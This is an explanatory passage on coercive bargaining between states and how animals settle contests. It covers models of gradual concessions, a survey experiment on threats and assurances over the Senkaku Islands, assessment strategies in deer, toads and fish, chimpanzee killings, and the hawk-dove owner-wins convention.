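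B foresees all of this and still accepts, because it would never gain by fighting. At the start, keeping half of the territory forever would be worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 to B. A war would be worth 5 − 1 = 4. Accepting the whole series of losses is also worth 4, because most of them are far in the future.

The process stops if power depends less on territory. Suppose a state with 80 percent of the land would win a war only 65 percent of the time, and its chance of winning changes by half a percentage point for each percentage point of territory. With the same costs and δ of 0.9, the division settles at 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B. If A began with 80 percent, it would have to give some back, because B would have too little land for its strength and would be willing to fight. But when small gains in territory bring large gains in power, the side that begins with more eventually takes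 all or nearly all of it.

Peace can fail if a concession, such as control of a mountain pass, brings a sudden jump in power, because there may then be no slice of territory small enough to concede without causing war. In Fearon's model, even a small jump can cause war if the states are patient and the side making demands would rather fight than stop. Powell thinks this result comes too easily, because one-time costs of war become trivial to states that care mainly about the distant future. If war instead destroys a lasting fraction d of the territory's value, the attacker's chance of winning has to jump by at least d/(1 − d), again 11 percentage points when d is a tenth, so a mountain pass that raised it by only 2 points would not be enough to cause war.

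### Why a strong side's promises are hard to believe

A compellent threat is meant to make its target change what it is doing or hand something over. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that such a threat works only with an assurance, a promise not to punish the target or demand more from it if it complies. A target that expects punishment either way has little reason to obey.

Cebul and colleagues argue that power makes a challenger's threats more believable and its assurances less so. A challenger that is likely to win a war is more willing to start one if the target refuses, but it is also better able to make another demand if the target agrees. This can be true even if the first concession does not change the balance of power. Weaker challengers have less of this problem because they are less able to enforce a second demand.

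A side may resist in order to look tough. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, uses a model of crisis bargaining to explain why compellent threats often fail against much weaker states. A target that gives in harms its reputation, which invites future demands. If the challenger knows how great this harm is, it can compensate with a smaller demand or a side payment, and the target will accept. Sechser argues that strong challengers are more likely to underestimate the harm. His example is the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939.

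Suppose a target holds 0.5 and expects 0.1 from war. If only the present dispute mattered, it would give up as much as 0.4 to avoid fighting. But if giving in would lead to later losses worth 0.05, which the target could avoid by fighting now, it will give up no more than 0.35. A challenger that thinks those losses are only 0.02 will demand 0.38 and get a war. This can happen even when both sides agree on the military balance, because the challenger's mistake is about how much the target would later lose by looking weak.

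Cebul and colleagues think a simpler explanation is often enough. The target may believe that the challenger will keep making intolerable demands even if it gives in, so it resists to keep what it has for as long as it can, whether or not it expects resistance to deter anyone. If the target is resisting as a deterrent, as in Sechser's explanation, the challenger should offer more. But a target that expects endless demands may assume that the challenger will later take back whatever it offers, so the challenger has to make its restraint believable.

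Fear of future demands cannot explain a war by itself. In Fearon's model of gradual concessions, the target knows that more demands are coming but gives in anyway, because the challenger asks for little enough each time. The challenger must also ask for too much at once, either because it misjudges the target, as Sechser argues, or because what it wants cannot be divided into small enough pieces.

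### A survey experiment on threats and assurances

In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to advise on an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader promised peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if Washington refused. Experts in the story said these measures meant provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

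The researchers randomly varied two facts. The first was whether the United States or China had military superiority in the region. The second was whether China had kept to a 2020 agreement to divide another group of islands with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam for more. The table shows how much each fact changed the average answer. Respondents answered the first two questions on five-point scales and the third on a four-point scale.

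| Question | China is stronger | China kept its deal with Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Would China carry out its threat if refused? | +0.40 | No clear change |
| Would China leave American forces alone if the United States conceded? | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| How firmly should the United States resist? | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Chinese strength made the threat more believable and the promise less believable, as the theory predicts. But its effect on the threat was about twice as large as its effect on the promise, and respondents were less willing overall to resist a stronger China. A record of restraint made them about 13 percent less willing to resist and did not weaken the threat.

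The experiment supports the claim that assurances matter, but it does not show that a stronger challenger is more likely to fail. Cebul and colleagues reply that the typical respondent thought China was only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra strength could still make the threat more convincing. If the target already fully believed the threat, more strength might only increase its distrust. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The respondents were also advising a superpower about islands that another country administered, which is very different from a weak state deciding whether to give up its own land.

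Pride may also make a threatened side more determined to resist. *Coercion and Provocation* uses survey experiments to study why threats and force often seem to increase a target's resolve, and proposes an explanation based on reputation and honor. If so, a promise of restraint may not be enough to secure a deal, because the target also minds being seen to give in.

### What makes a promise more credible

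A record of restraint can help in two ways. If the target is unsure of the challenger's aims, the record may show that they are limited. It may also be an asset that the challenger would lose by breaking its word. Cebul and colleagues note that only the second can solve a commitment problem, because in such a problem the target already knows that the challenger would otherwise gain by cheating.

Their example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor. He took no territory from Austria after defeating it, and after defeating France as well, he used a series of treaties to build a reputation for restraint. In their account, this helped delay an alliance between France and Russia for several decades, until his successors undid his work. Bismarck needed other governments to trust him again. A challenger that could take everything at once, and that would not need anyone's trust later, would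 have much less to lose by breaking a promise.

Leaders can also make promises in public, so that breaking them would hurt the leaders politically at home. Cebul and colleagues cite a model by the political scientists Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus in which such promises help to resolve crises. But Cebul and colleagues doubt that the method is reliable, because other research suggests that voters may not punish leaders much for going back on their word.

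It may also help if the present dispute is unlike any that might follow. Giving up a fishing ground reveals more about whether a state would fight for the next fishing ground than about whether it would fight for its capital. Cebul and colleagues suggest this idea for future research but have not tested it.

A broken promise can also make later promises less credible. Before Libya dismantled its nuclear program, Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government, and Cebul and colleagues write that it arguably broke its word by doing so.

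## How do animals settle contests when one is visibly stronger?

Animal contests come closer than real wars to the basic model of war, in which only strength, the losses from fighting and the value of the prize matter. An animal that gives up a mate or a feeding place can usually leave, so it has less reason than a state to worry about what a stronger rival will demand next. Animal contests are also far more common than wars, and researchers can stage them.

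Rivals of the same species often hold back from serious violence. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz thought this restraint served the good of the species. In 1973, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed that it benefits the individual, because an animal does best to display harmlessly and fight in earnest only if its opponent does. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, suggest that Cold War theories of deterrence like Schelling's, which Price knew well, inspired the idea. But a threat of retaliation does not explain which animal gives way.

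### Strength and the value of the prize

Geoffrey Parker argued in 1974 that the harmless part of a contest lets animals find out which of them would win a serious fight, so that the weaker one can leave before it gets hurt. An animal's ability to win a fight over a resource is called its resource-holding potential (RHP), and it depends on traits such as size, weapons and stamina.

Whether an animal should withdraw also depends on how much each animal has to gain. In *So we all choose our own assessment rules?*, Parker (2019) restates his original rule using V, the value of the prize to an animal, and c, the rate at which fighting harms it, both measured by their effect on survival and reproduction. Animal B should withdraw if VB/cB is less than VA/cA.

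An animal that values a prize at V and bears a cost of c for each minute of fighting can fight for V/c minutes before its costs exceed the value of the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to each animal, and fighting costs 1 a minute for A and 2 a minute for B. A could fight for 10 minutes and B for only 5, so B should leave at once because it would reach its limit first. If the prize were worth 30 to B and still 10 to A, B could fight for 15 minutes, and A should leave even though it is still the better fighter.

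Peter Hammerstein and Parker showed in 1982 that this rule is an evolutionarily stable strategy in contests of endurance, meaning that once almost every member of a population follows it, a rare alternative cannot spread.

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, analyzed fights that risk injury. The prize is worth V, an injury costs D, and the larger animal wins a serious fight with probability x. If the larger animal is going to fight, a smaller one that fights back expects (1 − x)V − xD, while one that retreats gets nothing. The smaller animal should therefore retreat if

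D/V > (1 − x)/x.

If x is 0.9, the smaller animal should retreat when the harm from an injury would exceed one ninth of the prize's value. If x is 0.6, it should retreat only when the harm would exceed two thirds of that value.

This matches the condition for capitulation in Fearon's model if xD/V is the weaker side's cost of fighting and 1 − x is its chance of winning.

Maynard Smith and Parker also found, unexpectedly, that the opposite pattern is stable if D/V is greater than x/(1 − x), with small animals fighting and large ones giving way. When x is 0.6, the harm from injury must be more than 1.5 times the value of the prize. A large animal that broke the pattern would face a small opponent that does not back down, and it would lose four fights in ten. When x is 0.9, the harm must be more than nine times the value of the prize. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that this happens in nature,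 because the ordinary pattern is also stable under the same conditions and is more likely to evolve. Still, the result means that two rivals can both know which is stronger and use that knowledge to settle the contest in favor of the weaker one.

When the rivals are equally strong but one has more to gain, there are again two stable patterns. Either the animal with more to gain wins, or its rival does. For this case, Maynard Smith and Parker showed that a population that began by ignoring the difference would evolve the first pattern.

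Animals also misjudge each other. In another version of the model, half of the population is large and half is small, and a large animal always beats a small one. Each animal judges its opponent's relative size correctly only two times in three. Fighting an opponent that looks smaller and backing away from one that looks larger is still a stable strategy, as long as the harm from an injury is between about a fifth of the prize's value and 18 times that value. Some serious fights still happen, because two animals of the same size may each take the other for the smaller one. This is close to Blainey's account of war, in which both sides expect to win.

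### Learning during a contest

Some animals may find out which is stronger only by competing. Maynard Smith and Parker imagine two rams butting heads in a series of rounds. Winning the contest adds 10 to a ram's payoff, and losing each of the first five rounds subtracts 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in turn. Each ram knows how unequal the contest is, but not whether it is the stronger ram. The table shows the stable strategy for a ram that keeps losing.

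| Stronger ram's chance of winning each round | When a losing ram gives up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | After round 1 (28 percent of rams) or round 4 (72 percent) |
| 0.6 | After round 1 (14 percent), round 2 (17 percent) or round 4 (69 percent) |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | After round 3 |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | After round 2 |
| 0.95 to 1 | After round 1 |

When the stronger ram nearly always wins, a ram that loses once has enough evidence to leave. Most rams risk much more before quitting an evenly matched contest, because losing a round gives them no such evidence.

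Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar developed a more general model in 1983, the sequential assessment game. Each exchange, such as a push, gives each animal a sample of the difference in fighting ability, with some random error. The animal's estimate is the average of its samples so far. The typical error of this average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so it is half as large after four exchanges as after one.

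An animal quits when its estimate of its strength relative to its opponent's falls below a threshold. The threshold is very low at first, because one bad exchange may be bad luck, and it rises as the estimate becomes more reliable. Each exchange takes time and energy, so an animal that is probably weaker gains little by continuing. Natural selection sets the threshold. It is lower when the prize is more valuable, so animals persist longer.

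For example, suppose one sample has a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 unit, and a negative estimate means the animal is weaker. After n exchanges, an animal quits if its estimate is below −2/√n. This threshold is simpler than the one in Enquist and Leimar's model, but it changes with time in a similar way. The table compares a large true difference of 1 unit with a small one of 0.25.

| Exchanges so far | Typical error of the estimate | Threshold for quitting | Chance that the weaker animal's estimate is below the threshold: large difference | Same chance: small difference |
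|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 16% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1 | 50% | 7% |
| 16 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 98% | 16% |
| 64 | 0.125 | −0.25 | Almost 100% | 50% |

The weaker animal's estimate has an even chance of being below the threshold after four exchanges if the difference is large, but it takes 64 exchanges, 16 times as many, if the difference is a quarter as large. The stronger animal can also quit by mistake, and the chance that it does so after the first exchange is about 0.1 percent for the larger difference and 1.2 percent for the smaller one.

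The model predicts that very unequal rivals will settle their contests quickly, with displays that take little effort or risk. When rivals are closely matched, contests should last longer and become more dangerous, and the weaker animal should win more often. In Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?*, the biologists Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood add that contests between rivals of the same size should last equally long whether both animals are large or both are small.

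*Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981) presents a related model in which the speed of learning also matters. Natural selection favors short contests when the gap in strength is large, when the harm from fighting is great relative to the value of the prize, and when the animals learn a lot about each other's fighting ability from each round.

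### Deer, toads and fish

Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon studied red deer on the Scottish island of Rum during the autumn breeding seasons from 1974 to 1977. Stags there compete for groups of females, and their fights cause injuries and occasionally deaths. Clutton-Brock described the work in a 2016 interview with Hari Sridhar. The team could recognize 60 or 70 females and about as many males, spread over about 12 square kilometers. They recorded how often stags roared and fought and how their encounters ended. They also played recorded roars on the hillside, using large loudspeakers because the deer responded poorly to tinny recordings.

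Clutton-Brock and Albon concluded that stags use roaring contests to judge each other's fighting ability when neither is obviously larger. If roaring does not settle the contest, the two stags may walk side by side, and only then lock antlers.

In *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intra-sexual agonistic interactions*, Reby, McComb and colleagues later altered recorded roars to simulate callers of different sizes. Stags paid more attention to the larger-sounding callers and replied with more roars. They evidently hear size in a rival's voice, but roaring back more is not giving way, so this is weaker evidence that the sound of a larger rival prevents a fight.

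An experiment with common toads came closer to testing that. Male toads wrestle over females, and larger males have deeper croaks. In 1978, Nick Davies and Tim Halliday silenced males that were holding females and let medium-sized males approach them. During each approach, a loudspeaker played the croaks of a large or a small toad. The approaching males attacked less when they heard deep croaks, whether the silent male was large or small. They also attacked large males less than small ones when the croak was the same, so they must also have used another cue, perhaps the force of the defender's kicks.

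Enquist, Leimar and colleagues tested the sequential assessment game in 1990 by staging fights between males of a small cichlid fish, *Nannacara anomala*. The fish began with displays and beat water at each other with their tails, and later bit and wrestled with their mouths. Closely matched pairs fought longer and were more likely to reach the more dangerous stages, which also give better information about strength. Leimar and McNamara say the results agree qualitatively with the model. They add that some species do not fight in clear phases, and that theorists have not settled when or why such phases evolve.

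A study of another fish, *Zebrafish aggression on the sub-second time scale*, found that the larger fish won 20 of the 25 fights that had a clear winner. Fights tended to be shorter when the two fish differed more in size, although the correlation was moderate (−0.47). This correlation could arise without the loser comparing itself with the winner, because small animals may reach their own limits sooner, and in many species the loser seems to judge only itself. But the zebrafish fights were also shorter when the larger fish was bigger, which would not happen if each fish relied only on its own endurance.

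Some visibly weaker animals never start a serious fight. Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker, in *Dung fly struggles*, found that when two male dung flies struggled over a female, the attacker was almost always larger than the male guarding her. Maynard Smith and Parker cite Valerius Geist's observations of wild sheep. When a strange ram joined a group, his rank depended partly on his horn size, and only rams of about the same size fought.

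### Why size is hard to fake

In the models of war, a weak state gains by claiming to be strong, so its opponent ignores the claim. A small toad would also gain by sounding large, but it is too small to produce a deep croak, so other toads can believe that a deep croak comes from a strong rival.

Clutton-Brock told Sridhar that a weak or exhausted stag cannot keep roaring several times a minute, day and night, so a stag's rate of roaring reflects its condition. The pitch of the resonances in a roar also depends on the length of the vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the mouth. A stag can lengthen this passage by pulling its larynx down as far as its breastbone, but no further. Reby and McComb analyzed many roars from free-ranging stags and found that the lowest resonances a stag can reach carry information about its size.

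Clutton-Brock contrasts this explanation with the biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, in which a signal is reliable because it places a real burden on the signaler. Fearon's costly signals, such as mobilization, are more like Zahavi's, while a deep roar is convincing even if it burdens the stag very little.

A stag also has less reason to hide its strength than a state with a secret weapon, because a rival that hears a deep roar cannot grow larger before the fight. According to Leimar and McNamara, many weapons have evolved towards display. Horns and tusks tend to be short and very dangerous when they first evolve, then become larger and more elaborate and serve more to show a rival how strong their owner is.

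### How far the comparison with war goes

Models of war and of animal contests reach similar results, but animals do not have to work those results out. Animals that quit too early or too late leave fewer offspring, so over many generations natural selection can produce good rules for quitting. Experience may also help. Arnott and Elwood report that domestic pigs compare themselves with their rivals, but need earlier contests to become good at it. A government, however, may have to judge a kind of war that nobody has fought before, so it has no similar contests to learn from.

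Unlike the states in Fearon's model, animals also do not negotiate a division of the prize. In the animal models, one contestant gets all of it. Equal rivals therefore have to fight or wait each other out, unless they follow a convention such as letting the owner win. A visible gap in strength prevents fights between animals partly because it determines who gets a prize they cannot share. This reason for expecting a large gap to keep the peace does not apply to states that can share.

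An animal usually loses less by retreating than a state loses by capitulating. Maynard Smith and Parker compare the payoff from fighting for a territory with that from looking for another elsewhere. A government that gives up control of its country does not have that alternative.

Briffa (2014), in *What Determines the Duration of War?*, applied a test from animal research to 44 wars between pairs of states from 1823 to 2003. If the losing side quits after comparing its strength with the winner's, wars should last longer when the loser is stronger and end sooner when the winner is stronger. Briffa measured strength with an index that includes population, military spending and steel production. Wars lasted longer when either side was stronger, which does not fit this explanation, and their length was more closely linked to the winner's strength than to the loser's. But the data cover only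 wars, so they leave out any dispute in which the weaker state saw the gap beforehand and gave way without fighting.

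## Why do some animals fight on against a stronger rival?

An animal may keep fighting a stronger rival because it never compares its rival's strength with its own. Under self-assessment, an animal persists until the strain of fighting reaches a limit. The stronger animal wins because it has a higher limit or takes longer to reach it. In the sequential assessment game, by contrast, the weaker animal quits once it has learned enough about the difference in strength.

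*Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests* (Briffa and Elwood, 2009) describes two main versions of this idea. In the energetic war of attrition, which Robert Payne and Mark Pagel proposed in 1996, an animal is worn down only by its own exertion. Suppose an animal will use at most 40 units of energy in a fight and uses 2 a minute. It will quit after 20 minutes, whether its rival could have lasted 21 minutes or 100. Under Parker's rule, it would have left at once, but it would have needed to know its rival's limit.

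In Payne's cumulative assessment model of 1998, an animal's losses include both the effort of fighting and any harm its rival does, for example by biting. An animal that loses 2 units a minute through effort and gives up after losing 40 can fight for 20 minutes. If its rival inflicts another 2 units a minute, it gives up after 10. The animal still knows only how much it has lost, and nothing about its rival.

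An animal that was going to lose anyway wastes energy by fighting to its limit. But stamina is hard to see in advance, and some animals may lack the cognitive ability to judge a rival. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 11 Web Topics*, a supplement to a textbook on animal communication, describes a 1996 model in which animals differ in their reserves and never assess each other. Fighting without assessment can be a stable strategy if fighting does little harm relative to the benefit of winning, or if reserves vary widely between animals. Each animal commits a fixed fraction of its reserves to the contest, and the fraction is smaller when fighting does more harm.

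### How self-assessment can look like comparison

For years, biologists who found that contests ended sooner between less equal rivals took this as evidence of mutual assessment. *The mismeasure of animal contests* (Taylor and Elwood, 2003) showed that this inference was unsafe. When rivals differ greatly in size, the loser is usually small, and it may quit early because it has little stamina.

The table shows four invented fights. Each animal's limit is 10 times its size, and each minute of fighting uses up 2 units of that limit. In the cumulative model, the winner also inflicts damage equal to a quarter of its size on the loser each minute. For mutual assessment, the length of the fight is 48 divided by the difference in size.

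| Loser's size | Winner's size | Minutes: energetic war of attrition | Minutes: cumulative assessment | Minutes: mutual assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| 6 | 8 | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 30 | 12 | 8 |

In the energetic war of attrition model, animals do not compare themselves with their rivals, but the correlation between size difference and fight length is still −0.45. A researcher who looked only at that correlation could wrongly conclude that the animals were comparing themselves.

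Taylor and Elwood's remedy was to estimate the effects of the loser's and the winner's size separately, usually with a regression. Larger losers last longer in all three models, so the winner's size is more useful for telling the models apart. For example, if the winner's size rises from 8 to 12 against a loser of size 4, the fight stays at 20 minutes under the energetic war of attrition but falls from 12 minutes to 6 under mutual assessment.

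The fight also gets shorter under cumulative assessment, from 10 minutes to 8, because a larger winner does more harm. Briffa and Elwood therefore argue that even the separate regressions cannot prove mutual assessment. The zebrafish fights are also ambiguous, because the losers may have been responding to the harm they suffered rather than judging their rivals.

Briffa and Elwood suggest also looking at how a fight develops. In the sequential assessment game, animals may enter a more intense phase but keep a constant intensity within each phase, whereas in the two self-assessment models intensity can rise or fall within a phase. Fallow deer clash less often as a fight goes on, which fits self-assessment better. House crickets also move back and forth between milder and fiercer tactics, and losers seem to use more energy than winners, which suggests cumulative assessment.

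Body size can also be a misleading measure of strength. In *Weaponry and defenses in fighting animals*, Palaoro and Briffa (2017) modeled fights between rivals of equal size whose weapons grow faster than their ability to withstand them. In their model, fights last longer as rivals get larger, but only up to a certain size. Beyond that size, the weapons do so much damage that fights become shorter. A linear regression of fight length on body size could miss this pattern.

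### Which rule do most animals follow?

*All by myself?* (Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto, 2019) is a meta-analysis of the available studies on how contest length correlates with traits linked to fighting ability, such as size. Its database held 174 such correlations from 36 species, according to *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* (Massote, Palaoro and colleagues, 2025), which reused it.

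When researchers paired rivals at random, contests with stronger losers lasted longer, but the winner's strength had no consistent effect. The result was similar in species that fight with and without physical contact. When rivals were evenly matched, stronger pairs fought for longer, whereas mutual assessment predicts no difference. Pinto and colleagues concluded that most species settle contests as war-of-attrition models predict.

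Their other findings complicate this conclusion. Contests escalated less often when the rivals were less evenly matched. The weaker animals may have recognized their disadvantage, or they may have run out of stamina before the fight became intense. In most species, behavior also conflicted with at least one assumption of the war of attrition models.

Massote and colleagues expected animals with dangerous weapons to judge their rivals most carefully, since a mistake could injure them for life. They kept only the traits that had affected who won, added newer studies, and ended with 40 correlations for winners and 40 for losers, from 36 species. They found the opposite. In the 22 species that fight with weapons, the loser's strength predicted how long a contest lasted and the winner's did not, which indicates self-assessment. Of the 14 species with less dangerous contests, five seemed to use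 self-assessment, five mutual assessment, and four fitted neither.

One possible reason is that animals with large weapons are also better at withstanding a rival's weapons. In fiddler crabs, for example, males with stronger claws have a tougher shell where rivals grip them. Another possibility is that weapons evolve where losing a contest greatly reduces an animal's reproduction, so that it has to fight whoever the opponent is. Massote and colleagues favor this second explanation, but note that there are not yet good comparisons of the lifetime reproduction of winners and losers. The results also varied greatly between samples, so the average is a poor guide to any one species.

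Both meta-analyses rely on how long contests lasted. If an animal sees a larger rival and stays away, there may be no contest to time, so this method can miss the cases in which a visible gap in strength best deters a fight. By contrast, Oxford University Press' *Chapter 11 Summary*, from the same textbook, describes most species as exchanging signals and assessing each other before any physical fight. It limits the energetic war of attrition to a few species that fight with long chases.

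The two views are partly compatible, because an animal can change how it assesses a fight partway through. Massote and colleagues cite species that compare themselves with their rivals while displaying, then rely on self-assessment once they start using their weapons. A visible difference in strength may therefore prevent many fights but do less to end one that has begun.

### More than one rule

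In *Further mismeasures of animal contests*, Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa (2019) reject the practice of assigning one rule to each species. They argue that individuals of the same species may use different rules, and that an animal may change its rule with the opponent or during the fight. They also treat mutual assessment as the midpoint of a range that runs from using only information about oneself to using only information about the rival.

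Hermit crabs show why a single label may not fit how animals decide whether to give up a fight. An attacker raps its shell against the defender's to drive the defender out, which takes a lot of energy. The defender does not rap but monitors how vigorous the attacker is. Briffa, Lane and colleagues, in *Using ternary plots to investigate continuous variation in animal contest strategies*, suggest that the defender's decision may therefore depend heavily on the attacker's strength. They propose describing each decision by how much weight the loser gives to its own strength, its rival's strength and the value of the prize.

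This flexibility makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, since some mixture of the three could fit almost any result. Moore et al. (2008) complained that conclusive tests were rare, partly because many studies recorded too little of the animals' behavior. Haluts, Jordan and Gov (2023), in *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics*, still thought that experiments seldom gave more than anecdotal support for one class of models over another.

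A recent experiment suggests that some animals also use the average size of their rivals. In *The Effects of Proportional Processing and Multiple Opponents on Contest Assessment*, Green, Kelley and Caves (2025) put male green swordtail fish in a tank with a live female and showed them animated rivals of two sizes, one at each end. They tested 26 males in 330 usable trials. The larger the two rivals were on average, the less time a male spent near the bigger one. This average predicted his behavior better than his own size or the size difference between him and the bigger rival.

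The males may have been judging the overall strength of the competition. But the animated fish could not fight back, and the experiment measured time spent near a screen rather than decisions to quit a fight. It is therefore better evidence that fish notice the strength of several rivals than that they ignore relative strength in a real contest.

### Mistakes and bluffs

An animal that compares itself with its rival may still misjudge its own strength. In *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects*, Perkes and Laskowski (2025) modeled animals that can see a rival's size fairly well but are unsure of their own. On a scale from 1 to 100, the typical error is about 3 points for the rival's size and 20 for the animal's own. An animal of size 50 could easily think it was 70 and put great effort into fighting a rival of 60.

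After each contest, the animal revises its estimate of its own fighting ability by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence. A defeat lowers the estimate, so the animal puts less effort into the next contest and is more likely to lose again. The model reproduces the runs of wins and losses that biologists often observe, though simpler mechanisms might produce them too.

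A rival may also be bluffing. A deep croak is hard for a small toad to fake, but other signs of strength can stay visible after the strength has gone. Mantis shrimps, crustaceans that strike with powerful limbs, fight over the cavities they shelter in. For a few days after a shrimp molts, its new shell is too soft to fight effectively. Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell reported in 1983 that newly molted shrimps still defended their cavities by spreading their limbs in the usual threat.

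The bluff works because most shrimps that make the threat can carry it out. Suppose a challenger gains 10 by driving out a soft shrimp but loses 5 by challenging a hard one. If one threat in ten is a bluff, a challenge is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 on average, so the challenger should leave. It should challenge only if more than a third of the threats are bluffs. If bluffs become that common, some challengers will attack shrimps that really are stronger.

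Bluffs can be common when they are hard to detect or a mistake is harmful enough. A male fiddler crab that loses its large claw grows another that may be just as long but is lighter and weaker. Patricia Backwell and colleagues reported in 2000 that in some populations more than a third of the males had regrown claws, and that rivals did not seem to recognize them. This bluff can fool only an animal that assesses its rival, so it would make no difference under pure self-assessment.

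### When there is little to live for

An animal may see that it is weaker and fight anyway because it would lose nearly everything by retreating. Enquist and Leimar's *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990) extends the sequential assessment game so that a fight can end in death as well as retreat. The value of the prize compared with the value of the animal's future has an important influence on the result.

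A simpler calculation shows why. Let V be the offspring an animal can expect from winning the prize, and F the offspring it can expect later in life if it survives. Suppose the loser of a fight always dies. An animal that retreats can expect F. If it fights and wins with probability w, it can expect w(V + F), so it should fight if

w > F/(V + F).

An animal should fight when its chance of winning is greater than the share of its remaining reproduction that it would keep by retreating. If 90 percent of that reproduction depends on the prize, the animal should fight whenever its chance of winning is above 10 percent. If only 20 percent depends on the prize, it should fight only when its chance is above 80 percent. Seeing more clearly that its rival is stronger would not make the first animal retreat unless the gap were large enough to push its chance below 10 percent.

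In some fig wasps, males fight for females inside a fig, and a loser rarely gets to reproduce. Massote and colleagues report that these males fight with enlarged jaws, often kill each other, and do not quit even against stronger opponents. Male damselflies, by contrast, fight without weapons over mating sites, and a loser can look for another site or try to mate in some other way. Some damselflies assess their opponents.

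A weak animal may also fight on when it has no better chance elsewhere. The biologist Alan Grafen pointed out in 1987 that a rule cannot last if it permanently shuts some animals out of what they need to reproduce. If small animals always gave way to large ones and never found an uncontested prize, they would lose nothing by breaking the rule and fighting. Biologists call this the desperado effect.

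### When attacking costs almost nothing

The stronger side may also start a fight because it is so much stronger. Male chimpanzees defend a territory together, but members of a community often travel in small parties or alone, so a large party can come across a single male from a neighboring community. Several males may hold him down while others bite and beat him, leaving him little chance to injure any of them.

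In 1999, the primatologist Richard Wrangham proposed the imbalance-of-power hypothesis to explain these killings. It requires that neighboring groups be hostile and that one side sometimes outnumber the other so heavily that it can kill at very little risk. The attackers gain because killing a male leaves the neighboring group with fewer males to defend its territory later. The victim cannot give them this by running away or surrendering some food, so they gain more by killing him than they could by letting him live.

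Michael Wilson, Marc Hauser and Wrangham tested in 2001 whether chimpanzees' response to an intruder depends on how many of them there are. They played the call of a single unfamiliar male to parties of wild chimpanzees in Uganda. Parties with at least three adult males usually called back loudly and approached the speaker together. Parties with fewer males usually stayed quiet and approached less often. The experiment shows that chimpanzees take their own numbers into account, but not whether they would have killed a real intruder.

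In 2014, Wilson and colleagues compiled records from 18 chimpanzee communities and counted 152 killings, classing 58 as observed, 41 as inferred and 53 as suspected. In killings between communities, the attackers typically outnumbered the victims by about eight to one. In 2010, John Mitani and colleagues had found that the Ngogo community in Uganda expanded its territory by about 22 percent after a series of killings, mostly into the area where many of the killings had occurred. This supports the idea that attackers benefit, although the evidence comes from only one community, and an unusually large one.

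The main objection is that people may have caused much of the violence by feeding chimpanzees or destroying their habitat. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson makes this case site by site in *Chimpanzees, War, and History* (2023). Wilson and colleagues had found that killings were more common in communities with more males and at higher population densities, but not where human disturbance was greater. This weakens the claim that disturbance explains the overall pattern, though broad measures of disturbance could miss what happened at a particular site. Neither side's evidence shows directly that natural selection favored killing.

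Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and they also split into parties. But the 2014 study found only one suspected killing in four bonobo communities. Wrangham has argued that bonobo parties are larger and more stable, so males are less often alone and exposed to attack. Bonobos from different communities also sometimes mix peacefully, which suggests that they are less hostile to begin with.

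## Can a convention settle a contest without a comparison of strength?

Two equally strong animals can avoid a fight if both follow the same convention about which gets the prize. Biologists usually study such conventions with the hawk-dove game, in which two animals compete for a prize worth V. Hawks always fight, and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C. Doves only display, and they retreat if the other animal attacks. Two hawks each expect (V − C)/2, because each has an even chance of winning. A hawk that meets a dove gets V, and the dove gets nothing. Two doves each win half the time, so each expects V/2.

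Suppose V is 2 and C is 4. When nearly every animal is a dove, doves average 1 from a contest but a hawk gets 2, so hawks spread. When nearly every animal is a hawk, hawks average −1 but a dove gets 0, so doves spread. The population stabilizes at half hawks and half doves. Both types then average 0.5, and a quarter of all contests are fights between two hawks.

### The owner-wins rule

Maynard Smith and Parker added a strategy they called "bourgeois," in which an animal fights if it is the owner and retreats if it is the intruder. In their model, ownership can be an uncorrelated asymmetry, a difference between rivals that does not affect who would win a fight. The table shows what one animal would get in a population that follows this rule, if it is the owner in half its contests.

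| What the animal does | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always plays hawk | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Always plays dove | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Follows the reverse rule | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A hawk does worse than the rest of the population because it attacks owners that fight back. A dove does worse because it sometimes gives up a prize it could have kept. Neither can spread as long as V is less than C. If V were 6 and C were 4, an intruder that attacked would expect (6 − 4)/2 = 1, which is better than retreating.

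The reverse rule, under which owners retreat and intruders take over, is just as stable. Under it, the two middle columns of the table change places and the averages stay the same. The model therefore explains how ownership could settle a contest, but not why owners should win. In nature, owners nearly always do. *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) reports only two species in which intruders had been seen to displace owners as a rule: a social spider and captive goldeye, a fish.

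Either rule works only because each animal expects the other to follow it. If an intruder attacked anyway, the owner would expect −1 from fighting back and 0 from retreating. An intruder would therefore get the prize if it could convince the owner that it would attack no matter what.

### Did butterflies follow the rule?

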